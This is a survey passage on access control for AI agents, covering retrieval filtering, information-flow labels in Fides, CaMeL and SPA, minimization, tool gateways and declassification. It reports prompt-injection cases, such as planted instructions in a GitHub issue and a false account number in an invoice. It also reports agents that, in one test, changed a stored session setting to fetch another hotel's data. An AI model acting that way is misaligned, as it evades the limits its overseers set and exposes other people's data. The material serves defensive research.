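A tool can run under the right identity and still let the model choose which records to request. Baig and colleagues tested agents working on one hotel for a user who had access to three. In the first version, the tool took a hotel number as an argument, and the server checked that the user had a right to that hotel. The user's message then gave a plausible business reason to fetch another hotel's figures. Agents tried to fetch them in 26 of 41 trials, and the server allowed all 26. The user had asked for the figures and had a right to them, but the results show that checking the user's rights can't hold an agent to a narrower task.

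In the second version, the tool had no hotel argument and the server took the current hotel from the session, so the agent could not name another hotel in a call. But in 12 of 56 trials the agent still got another hotel's data, because it could run other commands and used them to change the stored setting that identified the current hotel. The limit therefore has to depend on a setting the agent cannot change. A third version kept the hotel argument and added an instruction never to fetch another hotel's data. No agent tried to do so in 33 trials, but this version was tested only on Claude and GPT-5.6 models, and the GPT-5.6 models had refused even without the instruction.

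### Permissions in document retrieval

Assistants often search documents instead of querying tables. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits documents into passages, finds the passages closest in meaning to the user's question, and adds them to the model's context. This search doesn't check permissions, so the best match for Dana's question may be a passage from a colleague's customer file.

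Windley (2026), in *Authorization Before Retrieval*, argues that permissions must limit the search itself. The application, not the user, selects the extra text that the model reads. If it selects by relevance alone, an innocent question from a junior analyst can bring in executive pay or merger documents. Telling the model in the prompt to keep such material confidential does not enforce confidentiality, and Windley writes that by then "it is already too late" because the model has the text.

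His solution uses Cedar, a language for writing access policies. Before the search, the software knows who is asking and what they want to do, but not which documents will match. Cedar evaluates the policy as far as it can and returns the conditions that remain. For Dana, the policy might allow support workers to read letters about their own customers unless the legal department has marked them. What remains is a test on each letter:

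```
letter.support_worker = "dana" AND letter.label != "legal"
```

The application translates this into a filter for the document store, which ranks only the letters that pass. Cedar's support for this kind of partial evaluation is still experimental.

#### Filtering before or after the search

The main alternative, which OpenFGA recommends, is to search everything and remove forbidden results before the model reads them. The software either checks each result against the user's permissions or fetches the list of documents the user may read and keeps only the results on that list.

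Suppose Dana asks which of her customers have disputed a late fee, and the assistant retrieves the ten most relevant letters. Seven of the letters are about her colleagues' customers.

| Filter | Letters the search returns | Letters the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, of which 7 are forbidden | All 10 |
| After the search | The same 10 | The 3 that Dana may read |
| Before the search | The 10 most relevant that Dana may read | All 10 |

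Both filters keep the seven forbidden letters from the model. The later filter leaves the assistant with only three letters, even if Dana's own files contain more disputes that ranked eleventh or lower, so the assistant may tell her that only three customers complained. Retrieving more results helps but takes longer. Dana handles only 4% of the customers, so if relevance is unrelated to who handles a customer, the software would need to retrieve about 250 results to end up with ten she is allowed to see.

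Windley's argument rules out relying on the prompt, but it doesn't favor filtering before the search over filtering after it, since both keep forbidden text out of the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after the search the easiest method to build and the weakest, because the store has already released the forbidden passages and only one filter separates them from the model. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed that when a database runs a query before applying the permission filter, differences in timing or ranking can reveal the contents of records it withheld. This is an exception to the claim that a record never returned cannot leak. It also applies to PostgreSQL's row-level security, because the database sometimes runs simple comparisons before applying the policy to save time.

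Filtering before the search usually requires the store to keep a copy of the permissions with every passage. When the firm reassigns a customer, it has to update the permissions on all of that customer's passages, and until it does, the search uses the old assignment. A check after the search can use current permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore combines the two in its example of an insurance claims officer, with a separate store for the most restricted documents. The best arrangement also varies by user. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) finds that filtering afterwards is more efficient for someone who is allowed to read a large part of the collection, as Dana's supervisor might be.

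Arceo and Narsing compared document retrieval with and without permission checks. They divided 300 synthetic documents among a finance, an engineering and a legal department, and had users ask about other departments' material. Without checks, 98% to 100% of these requests returned at least one forbidden passage, and with checks none did. In a test of 90 requests that contained prompt injection, 62% to 80% retrieved forbidden passages without checks and none did with them. Zero is the expected result when each document has one owner and the labels are correct, so the test mostly confirms that the software worked as designed. The results without checks show that an unrestricted search readily returns other departments' documents, even when nobody is attacking it.

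### Resource permissions for services the firm doesn't control

A row policy requires control of the database, and token exchange requires a service that accepts the resulting token. A firm whose assistant works through another company's website may have neither. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, March 2026) describes a system for such cases that sits between the agent and the application and checks permissions.

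AC4A arranges an application's resources in a tree. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days, and permission for a month covers all its days. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent calls the application, a permission function uses the call's name and arguments to determine the permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the permissions the user has granted together cover all of them.

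In one demonstration, the user gives an agent permission to read June 2026 in a calendar. The agent can check availability in June, but it can't read July, which is a different resource, or add an event on 29 June, which is a different action. The same permission applies when the agent uses the calendar's web page. A configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions, and the software covers the forbidden parts before the agent sees the page. With permission to read June, the agent sees the calendar but not the button for saving an event.

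An AC4A permission is attached to a resource, so it applies to every tool or page through which the agent might reach that resource. Progent's rules instead apply to the arguments of a particular tool.

The guarantee holds even if the agent is mistaken or malicious, but it depends on the permission function, the configuration file and the permissions the user grants. If the function reports that a call reads only January when it also reads half of February, an agent with permission for January gets the extra weeks too. Parts of a web page that the configuration file doesn't mention stay visible, so a redesign could expose information. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Outlook calendar without Microsoft's help, but they consider such files fragile and call their upkeep the most significant practical limitation. Their only evidence is two case studies, which show that the method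 can work but don't measure how often mappings are wrong.

AC4A also has to determine what a call will reach before the call runs. This is easy for a calendar because the dates are in the arguments. For `read_invoice`, AC4A has the same difficulty as Progent in matching an invoice to its customer. A firm that owns the database can leave that matching to a row policy.

### Dana's invoices

Dana's firm owns its billing database, so it can use the row policy, the column limits and token exchange together. Her assistant calls `read_invoice` for invoice 8841, which belongs to one of her customers, and receives the amount, status and due date. It then calls the same tool for invoice 9277, which belongs to a colleague's customer, and receives nothing, as if the invoice did not exist. The colleague's assistant can make the same call and receive the invoice.

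Both workers use the same tool with the same call-time check, but for Dana the tool returns invoices for only 400 of the firm's 10,000 customers. If a planted instruction told the agent to collect every invoice in the firm, it could retrieve only those customers' invoices, although Dana's email needs only one.

The database's control over an invoice ends once it returns the invoice to Dana, who may read it. Liu and colleagues therefore treat blocking an unauthorized retrieval and preventing disclosure in an answer as separate outcomes. Dana may read both customers' invoices, but that permission doesn't determine whether details from one customer's invoice may go into an email to the other customer. The row policy has no information about the email, and the email tool receives only the finished text, with no record of which invoice it came from.

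## The case for controlling what enters the context and where it may go

Advocates of controlling the context want the email tool to have a record of any restrictions on the data used in a message. A database can control who reads an invoice but not who receives a sentence the model later writes from it, so the restriction has to stay with the data until the assistant tries to send something.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) takes the same view of personal data, based on contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. An agent may need to mention the user's medications when booking a doctor's appointment, but not when booking a restaurant table. A fixed list of secrets can't express this, because whether the agent should share something depends on the recipient and the task.

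An agent can leak information even when no one is attacking it. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a user, Alex, asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to see the figures yet. The agent is allowed to read both emails and send replies, so it would pass every check on tools and records even if it gave Marco the figures. An output filter might catch them, but it can't guarantee to, because it has to infer their source from the finished text alone.

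### Labels that list the permitted readers

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along as the data moves, and checks it before release. A label can simply list the people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, illustrate how such labels combine. If users A, B and C may read document x, and B, C and D may read document y, then only B and C may read anything derived from both:

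{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A summary of documents x and y could reveal something about y to user A, who has no right to read y, and something about x to user D, who has no right to read x. Adding sources to a text can shorten its list of permitted readers but never lengthen it. A message passes the check if every recipient is on its list.

In Microsoft's example, Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Once the agent has read both, its reply has the label {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send him the reply without asking.

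Suppose Dana's firm now lets her assistant send email, and the two customers with similar names in her search are Olga Berg and Oskar Berg. The assistant reads an invoice for each.

| Text | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Olga's invoice | Dana, Olga |
| Oskar's invoice | Dana, Oskar |
| Anything the model writes after reading both | Dana |

An email to Olga fails the check, and so does an email to Oskar. The assistant can still show the draft to Dana.

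The check refuses the email to Olga even if it quotes only her own balance, because nobody can be sure that Oskar's invoice didn't influence the rest of the email. In ordinary software, a program can trace which variables went into a result. But a language model reads its whole context as one stream of text, and any part of it may affect any word of the output, even without being copied. The safe default is therefore to give the model's output the combined label of everything in its context.

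However, labels soon become too strict to be useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with the labels of everything else. Researchers have looked for less cautious rules. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which messages influenced the model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The second answer can have a looser label because the model produced it without reading the other messages. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled passage influenced a proposed action, then shows the most influential passages to another model, which allows or denies the action.

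### How Fides tracks labels and checks calls

Costa and colleagues built the safe default into Fides, a planner, which is the software that decides after each message whether to query the model, run a tool or finish. Fides gives data two labels, one listing the permitted readers and the other marking the data as trusted or untrusted. To guard against prompt injection, it treats anything derived even partly from an untrusted source as untrusted.

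A simple planner with labels would work as follows.

1. The conversation starts with the firm's instructions and Dana's request. By default, both are trusted and anyone may read them.
2. When a new message arrives, the planner adds it to the history and combines its label with the label of the history.
3. The model's next output takes the label of the history. If the output is a tool call, so does every argument the model wrote.
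4. Before the call runs, ordinary code compares these labels with the policy for that tool. For `send_email`, every recipient must be on the label of the text. If the check fails, the call does not run.
5. The tool's result takes the combined label of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. The planner then returns to step 2.

Once Dana's assistant has read both invoices, this planner can't email any customer for the rest of the conversation. Fides avoids the problem by keeping restricted data out of the history. When a tool returns a result, Fides checks whether adding each field would make the history's label stricter. If it would, Fides stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call, and Fides fills in the contents, with their own label, just before the check.

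The model can't draft an email from an invoice it hasn't read, so it calls a tool named `query_llm`. This tool gives the invoice and an instruction to a separate model that has no tools of its own. The answer goes into a new variable, with the combined label of everything that went into it. In Dana's case, the labels would develop like this:

| Step | Simple planner | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Dana makes her request | History: everyone | History: everyone |
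| The assistant fetches Olga's invoice | History: Dana, Olga | History: everyone; `invoice_1`: Dana, Olga |
| It fetches Oskar's invoice | History: Dana | History: everyone; `invoice_2`: Dana, Oskar |
| It drafts an email from Olga's invoice | Draft: Dana | `draft_1`: Dana, Olga |
| It tries to email the draft to Olga | Refused | Allowed |

If the model confuses the two customers and drafts the email from `invoice_2`, the draft has the label {Dana, Oskar}, so the email to Olga fails.

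Some tasks require the planning model to know what a variable contains. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to write to Olga only if her invoice is overdue. The model can call `inspect` to read the invoice, but the history then takes on the invoice's label. Or it can have the separate model answer only yes or no. Fides records the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text. A yes or no leaves little room for a planted instruction, but it can still be confidential, for example if it reveals whether Oskar has paid.

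Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what someone can infer from which tools the agent calls or in what order. If the assistant emails Olga only when Oskar has paid, the email's arrival reveals that he has paid, even if all its text comes from Olga's own invoice. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter property that would prevent this, but it would forbid almost all outgoing calls once the agent had read something confidential.

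The researchers tested Fides on the AgentDojo benchmark. Without policy checks, 152 prompt injection attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner. With the checks on, none succeeded against Fides, after they excluded a few cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. However, Fides created variables in these tests only for untrusted data, not confidential data, so the results don't show how well a model would handle Dana's two hidden invoices.

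### Planning without reading the data

Fides lets the planning model read restricted data at the price of a stricter label. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the data away from the planning model altogether. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it divides the work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and turns it into a program. The quarantined model reads whatever the tools return, but it can't change the program. For Dana's request, the program might look like this:

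```
invoice = read_invoice(8841)
draft = quarantined_model("Write a reminder about this invoice", invoice)
send_email(to=invoice.customer_email, body=draft)
```

An instruction hidden in the invoice could spoil the wording of the draft, but it couldn't add a refund, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the invoice. A false email address in the invoice would still be dangerous, since the program would send the draft there. CaMeL therefore also attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's, which grant the right to use a file. Before each call, CaMeL applies a policy for that tool, which might require the address to come from the customer database. Such policies can be more specific than a list of readers, but the protection depends on someone writing the right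 policy for every tool.

A CaMeL plan is written in advance, so it also can't depend on what the tools return, whereas Fides can inspect a variable and change its plan (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*).

SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The model writes the plan in a small language with only six kinds of step, so ordinary code can follow every value from its source to its destination. The check also covers conditions. If a step runs only when Oskar has paid, it inherits the restrictions on Oskar's invoice, so SPA can refuse the indirect leak that Fides permits. If a plan fails, SPA ends the request and doesn't let the model try again, because an attacker could exploit repeated attempts.

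SPA is meant for agents that keep results from one request to the next. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday tells it to pay. If an attacker has put a false account number in the invoice, the number can remain in storage overnight. SPA stores each result with its label. On Tuesday the planning model receives only a description of the stored invoice, such as its format and what it represents. The contents return with Monday's label while the plan is running. On a version of AgentDojo with linked requests, one type of attack succeeded 0.2% of the time.

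Stored labels can go out of date. If Dana's firm moves Olga to a colleague on Monday evening, the stored label still lists Dana on Tuesday. SPA also has to label results before the tools run, so it derives each label from the tool's policy and inputs. Olga's and Oskar's invoices both come from `read_invoice` and would normally get the same label, and SPA then could not determine whether Olga or Oskar may receive the email.

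### Keeping unneeded data out of the context

If the assistant had never read Oskar's invoice, the invoice could not have affected Olga's email. Context minimization prevents such effects by giving the model only the data its task requires. It is stricter than the row policy, because Dana has a right to Oskar's invoice but doesn't need it for this email.

AirGapAgent, a 2024 design by Bagdasarian and colleagues, uses two models. The first, the minimizer, reads the user's task and personal data and selects the data the task needs. The second then talks to the outside party, with access only to the selected data. The outside party's messages never reach the minimizer, so a made-up story in them can't change the selection. If the outside party asks for something the minimizer left out, the agent refers the question to the user.

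Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design with invented user profiles and tasks such as booking a table. A conventional agent based on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% after a single message with a made-up reason for disclosure. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. It can still fail because the minimizer is a language model and can select too much data. The profiles were also simple lists of 26 facts, much easier to sort than a real inbox.

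Current systems apply the same idea at other points in the agent loop:

- Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, deal with agents that operate a computer screen. Many of these agents send everything on the screen to a remote model, including private notifications. MINIM runs on the user's device and scores each item for sensitivity and for relevance to the task. It then keeps the item, replaces it with something less specific or removes it.
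- Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, reduce what the agent sends to its tools. Their software rewrites the arguments of each call so that they contain no more personal data than the tool needs. In a test of 307 calls, it reduced a measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and the rewritten arguments all remained valid for the task.
- Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes agents that write a program to move data between tools. The model sees only what the program returns to it, so contact details can go from a spreadsheet to a sales database without entering the context. The software can also replace personal details with placeholders before the model reads them.

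*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) argues for acting this early because a recipient's system doesn't have to protect data it never receives. But minimization doesn't check where the remaining data goes. Even with placeholders, Dana's assistant could put Oskar's placeholder in Olga's email, and the software would fill in his balance. Labels would catch that mistake. Minimization also makes labels less restrictive. If the assistant reads only Olga's invoice, its context is labeled {Dana, Olga}, and the email to Olga passes without needing variables.

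It is often hard to tell in advance what information a task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with keeping information flows minimal and appropriate while the agent is reasoning. If Dana asks which of the two Bergs disputed a late fee, the assistant has to read both records to answer.

### Checks between the agent and its tools

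Fides, CaMeL and SPA all change how the agent plans. A firm that buys its assistant from another company may be unable to do that, but it can often place a check on the connection between the assistant and the tools.

Such a check can't detect what the model does with a text between two calls. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested a system that checked labels when data moved through a special channel. Once the agent had read a text, it could put that text into an ordinary argument without its label. The system prevented this by giving the agent a reference in place of the text, much as Fides does with variables. This worked only if the agent had no other way to obtain the text.

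The alternative is to assume that anything the agent has read may be in its next call. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) takes this approach with SAMOS, a gateway that passes all calls between an assistant and its MCP servers. A developer or administrator labels each tool "high" or "low" according to the confidentiality of what it reads and where it writes. The gateway keeps a label for the whole session and blocks calls that would break the policy. In a case based on a real weakness in GitHub's MCP server, an agent reads a public issue containing planted instructions to copy information from private repositories. Reading the issue makes the session public, so SAMOS blocks the agent from opening a private repository.

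SAMOS labels tools rather than records because labelling every record takes a lot of work. With only two levels, it can't distinguish Olga from Oskar. A single label also doesn't fit a tool that reads both public and private data. Ntousakis suggests either splitting such a tool in two or having it report the confidentiality of each result.

Microsoft has proposed a way for MCP servers to label individual results, using a field the protocol already provides for extra information. Assistants that don't recognize the labels can ignore them. Microsoft has also added Fides to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats output from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If Dana's firm forgot to label `read_invoice`, the framework would let the assistant email any invoice to anyone.

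*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) places the check on every tool call and keeps it outside the model's context, because many defences rely on the model to notice when someone is trying to obtain private information. An attacker can avoid detection by presenting the disclosure as routine work, for instance by inviting the agent to complete its part of a shared document. The agent doesn't see this as a request for information, so it never starts the procedure for obtaining consent.

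The FlowSeal system intercepts an agent's call to write to a shared document, regardless of the agent's reason for making it. Each protected record has an owner and a list of people who may receive it. When the agent reads a record, FlowSeal logs it. When the agent tries to write or send something, FlowSeal checks the destination. It allows recipients the owner has approved and blocks those on a list of untrusted accounts. For anyone else, a separate model compares the proposed text with the records the agent has read. In the test with shared documents, FlowSeal cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%.

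All these checks apply only to calls they can detect. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends these checks to shell commands, which can read a file and send its contents elsewhere without showing the agent anything. It records which files each command actually reads. It also stores labels with the files, so that later sessions apply the same restrictions.

Dana originally planned to send the email herself, which would take the text outside the tracked system. The assistant may show her a draft based on both invoices, because she is allowed to read both. If she pastes it into an ordinary mail program, the label is lost and nothing stops her from sending Oskar's balance to Olga. The firm would need a mail program that can read the label, or an assistant that warns Dana that the draft draws on another customer's invoice.

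### Declassification

Sometimes the firm has a good reason to release data more widely than its label allows. Suppose Olga offers to pay Oskar's invoice, and he asks the firm to send her the balance. The label on his invoice is {Dana, Oskar}, so the email fails until someone authorizes an exception, which is called declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that earlier research sorts declassification rules by what someone may release, who may release it, where and when. Each of its own exceptions lets one agent release an exact text to one recipient, once. Such an exception would let the assistant email Oskar's balance to Olga, but not discuss his account with her later.

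A list of readers doesn't settle who may authorize the release, because a person may have the right to read an invoice without having the right to share it. Systems give different answers:

| System | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| FlowSeal | The owner of the record, who can approve a recipient |
| Microsoft's prototype | The assistant's user, who sees which recipients would gain access |
| Fides | A policy written in advance, which may release short answers such as yes or no |

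In FlowSeal, Oskar would have to agree, which suits personal data. In Microsoft's prototype, Dana would decide, so the firm would rely on her to know what Oskar wants. She could also approve the wrong email. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. A useful request would therefore include a warning that the email reveals Oskar's balance to Olga, not just the question of whether to send it.

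Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a general option to declassify data. If an untrusted email lists ten tasks, their agent can ask the user to approve the email as a source of instructions, and that one approval covers all ten. For confidential data, the agent asks about each call separately, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation.

An attacker who could trigger declassification, the release of data beyond its permitted readers, would defeat the whole system. Microsoft, like Kolluri and colleagues, therefore uses robust declassification, which allows such a release only if untrusted data had no influence on the decision. This rule treats any release free of that influence as intentional, which is wrong for Dana's accident. Costa and colleagues give a company database as an example of a trusted source, so the assistant could read both invoices there,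 confuse the two customers and send Olga the wrong balance without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the firm has to check the list of readers even when everything in the context is trusted.

FlowSeal also needs a way to let harmless messages through, since otherwise the agent could send almost nothing to an unapproved recipient after reading a protected record. The separate model checks the proposed text against the protected records, without seeing the conversation, and outputs "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unapproved recipient unless this model wrongly outputs "SAFE". An attacker can't persuade the agent to skip the check, but whether the email goes out still depends on a language model's judgment of what the text reveals.

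## The case for letting the model and output filters decide what to withhold

FlowSeal consults a model only when its lists don't settle whether a recipient may have a text. The fourth position would rely on a model's judgment for most disclosures. The main argument for this is that whether a disclosure is proper depends on the recipient, the purpose and custom, which fixed rules capture badly.

Suppose Oskar tells Dana that he will pay late because he is in hospital. Dana asks the assistant for a note to her supervisor that requests extra time for some customers and suggests others for a sales campaign. The note should mention Oskar's hospital stay when it requests extra time for him, but not as a reason to leave him out of the campaign. Both mentions would have the same author, reader and source, so a row policy or a list of permitted readers would treat them alike.

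Whether an action is appropriate depends on context in the same way. *Context is Key for Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) points out that deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on its content, the user's goals and even the space left in the mailbox. Existing systems rely on hand-written policies or ask the user to confirm, and the paper argues that neither approach is workable for an agent that does many kinds of task. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that "no pre-defined rule, norm, or policy can be generic enough" for every situation.

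Labels also work poorly for ordinary documents. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) observe in *Contextual Candour* that large firms have millions of documents, and that a single passage may mix public revenue growth with a confidential acquisition. A label on the whole passage would either hide the public facts or expose the acquisition.

### Contextual integrity

Much of this work, like AirGapAgent, is based on the theory of contextual integrity, which dates from Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Nissenbaum later set the theory out as four theses in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019).

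The first equates privacy with the appropriate flow of information, not with secrecy. Tenants give landlords details of their finances, and no one loses privacy if both sides expect this. By this standard, an assistant that refuses to share anything protects privacy no better than one that shares the right things.

Second, an information flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social context, such as health care, education or family life. Nissenbaum prefers "norm" to "rule" because rules tend to be explicit and come from an authority, whereas norms may be unwritten, approximate or known only locally.

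The third thesis is that a complete norm specifies five parameters:

| Parameter | Question | Oskar's hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on? | Dana, through the assistant |
| Recipient | Who receives it? | Her supervisor |
| Subject | Whom is it about? | Oskar |
| Information type | What kind of information is it? | Health |
| Transmission principle | On what condition does it flow? | In confidence |

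Consent is the best-known of many transmission principles, which also include legal requirements and sales. Leaving out a parameter can hide a change. For example, defenders of a street camera may say that any passer-by could see the same people. Nissenbaum replies that those people could also see the passer-by, and the camera removes that reciprocity.

Both sentences of Dana's note have the same values for all five parameters and differ only in what the supervisor will use the information for. Nissenbaum reports that a colleague has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

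In the fourth thesis, Nissenbaum judges the norms themselves by the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. If patients fear that their records will reach employers, they may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of health care. She starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, which a new practice can overcome.

Unwritten and approximate norms are hard to list in advance, which supports relying on a model's judgment. However, Nissenbaum's theory doesn't require a model. She hopes its five parameters will let regulators and designers write more precise rules than "yes-flow or no-flow", and mentions formal languages for writing them. She adds that in a hospital's access control system, the setting limits how many combinations the rules must cover. The argument for judgment is therefore stronger for a general assistant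 than for one that only handles invoices.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) warn in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* that research on language models often borrows the theory of contextual integrity without its fundamental tenets, which can lead to wrong conclusions and flawed designs. For instance, a model that has learned only which topics are usually sensitive would ignore most of the theory's parameters.

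### Answers adjusted to the recipient

Access control normally either permits or refuses a request. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes deciding instead how much to say and in what form. The system would first evaluate the user's identity and relationships, the setting, the purpose of the request, and any legal or cultural norms. It would then adapt the answer by changing the level of detail, masking names and numbers, or paraphrasing.

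In their example, two employees ask an agent to summarize a quarterly financial report. Alice, a senior manager preparing for a board meeting, receives specific figures and client information. Bob, a junior analyst, receives an overview that omits the sensitive figures and client names and reduces the firm's confidential strategy to a general remark about exploring new markets. Column limits in a database could withhold the figures and names from Bob, but they couldn't restate the strategy in general terms.

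Li and colleagues propose that a separate engine, rather than the model doing the task, decide what to withhold, because an attacker can manipulate the task model through the text it reads. The engine would combine a language model's ability to interpret social situations with formal rules that an auditor can check. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and they list a suitable policy language and realistic tests among the things still missing.

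Answering Bob also requires a model to read information that Bob isn't allowed to see. Srivastav and colleagues make this requirement explicit. They reject filtering the documents before the model reads them, because the model may need the exact revenue of $42.5 million to tell an intern that the company was profitable. Advocates of data-level scoping want the documents filtered first.

### Four ways to make the decision

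Developers have four main ways to put this position into practice, and they often combine them.

| Method | What it works from | What it decides | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Everything in the model's context, including a privacy policy | What to include while writing | Reveals a fact despite the policy, or refuses a proper request |
| Role training | Everything in the context and the user's role | How much detail this role should receive | Gives a role too much or too little detail, or follows an old policy |
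| Pattern-based redaction | The characters of the text | Which strings to mask | Misses a paraphrase, or masks a harmless number |
| Model reviewer | A proposed answer, plan or tool call, usually with rules and the user's request | Whether to allow, block or revise it | Approves an improper disclosure, or blocks a proper one |

#### Written instructions

The simplest method is to describe the policy in the prompt. A firm can change the prompt in minutes and use it to express exceptions that would be awkward in code. Baig and colleagues' instruction never to fetch another hotel's data is an example.

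Models can refuse more accurately when they reason about permissions first. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, gave models a user's role, the tables and columns that role could read, and a question about the database. The models had to write a query or refuse. The researchers scored refusals by F1, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 when it reasoned about the permissions before answering and 0.74 when it didn't.

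A model can also be discreet without constantly refusing requests. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents on everyday requests. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 13.7% of scenarios and refused in only 1.7%, although most of the other agents leaked in more than half.

#### Training for roles

A model can be trained to follow an access policy. The best results for answers graduated by the user's role come from Srivastav and colleagues, who built a set of synthetic company records with eight layers of sensitivity, from public facts to board-level strategy. Interns may receive the first layer, analysts the first three, managers the first six and executives all eight. The model always receives the whole record, with the layers mixed together, and the system supplies the user's role.

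The training method was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training favours the ones that score best. A separate language model scores the answers. One part of the score rewards the level of detail that suits the role, and another penalizes any forbidden fact, even if it is paraphrased or given as a rounded figure.

After this training, Qwen-2.5-14B leaked at least one forbidden fact in 6.28% of its answers, compared with 46.52% with written instructions alone. Correctness rose from 89.63% to 96.39%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of leaks, which is the real goal, rose from 48.54% to 90.34%. The leak rate averages over all roles, including executives, who may receive everything, so it was somewhat higher for the other roles.

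Both parts of the score mattered. The leak rate was 31.20% without the penalty for forbidden facts and 29.84% without the reward for suitable detail. Removing the reward also led the model to give every role an answer of roughly the same length. Ordinary training on example answers did much worse, with a leak rate of 55.69%, because the examples contained only full answers and refusals, and nobody can write out every acceptable partial answer in advance.

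On medical records, the trained Qwen model leaked in 9.74% of answers, but a Llama model trained the same way leaked in 38.36%. Srivastav and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to score both the training and the tests, with different measures for each. Human reviewers largely agreed with GPT-4.1-Nano's judgments.

The method assumes a fixed policy and a single hierarchy of roles. Dana and her colleague have the same role but different customers, so training by role wouldn't teach the model whose invoices Dana may see. If the firm changed what support workers may receive, it might have to retrain the model.

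Klisura and colleagues also trained models to refuse forbidden database requests. Their best, a version of Mistral-7B, reached an F1 of 0.933. It refused 92.9% of the forbidden requests, and 93.6% of its refusals were justified. On a second collection of databases, which it had not trained on, its F1 fell to 0.663. Ordinary code produced the correct answers for this test by comparing tables and columns with the policy, so a firm could have used that code instead of a model. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well a model can learn a policy than of the need for a model to enforce it.

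Training models to reason about what to disclose may carry over better to new situations. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes training models on only about 700 synthetic examples to reason about contextual integrity. Inappropriate disclosure fell substantially while task performance held up, and the improvement transferred to PrivacyLens, a separate test with human annotations. A dedicated classifier may still be better for yes-or-no decisions. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), models that wrote the answers themselves were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than classifiers and tended to refuse too often.

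#### Pattern-based redaction

A redaction filter searches text for strings with a fixed format, such as account numbers or email addresses, and masks them. Some filters also use a small model to detect names. Redaction is well suited to such strings, and it treats the same text the same way however the user phrased the request.

The filter doesn't account for meaning. Srivastav and colleagues note that blocking the string "$42.5M" doesn't stop the model from writing "around forty million dollars". In Dana's case, a filter that masks every balance would remove Olga's balance from Olga's own reminder.

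In *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling*, Langiu (2026) uses a small model on the user's own machine to summarize and rewrite prompts before they go to an outside provider. It processes the whole conversation, because several harmless details can together reveal a secret. Langiu reports that it removed all personal secrets from synthetic prompts, but does not claim the same for institutional secrets, such as a firm's algorithms.

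#### A second model as reviewer

A second model, acting as reviewer, can focus on one question while the first does the task. Klisura and colleagues had one model write the database query and another compare it with the user's permissions. All four models they tested this way scored 0.87 to 0.88 on the first collection of databases. On the second they scored 0.82 to 0.85, well above the specially trained models. Long policies were harder for every method, and one reviewer's score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

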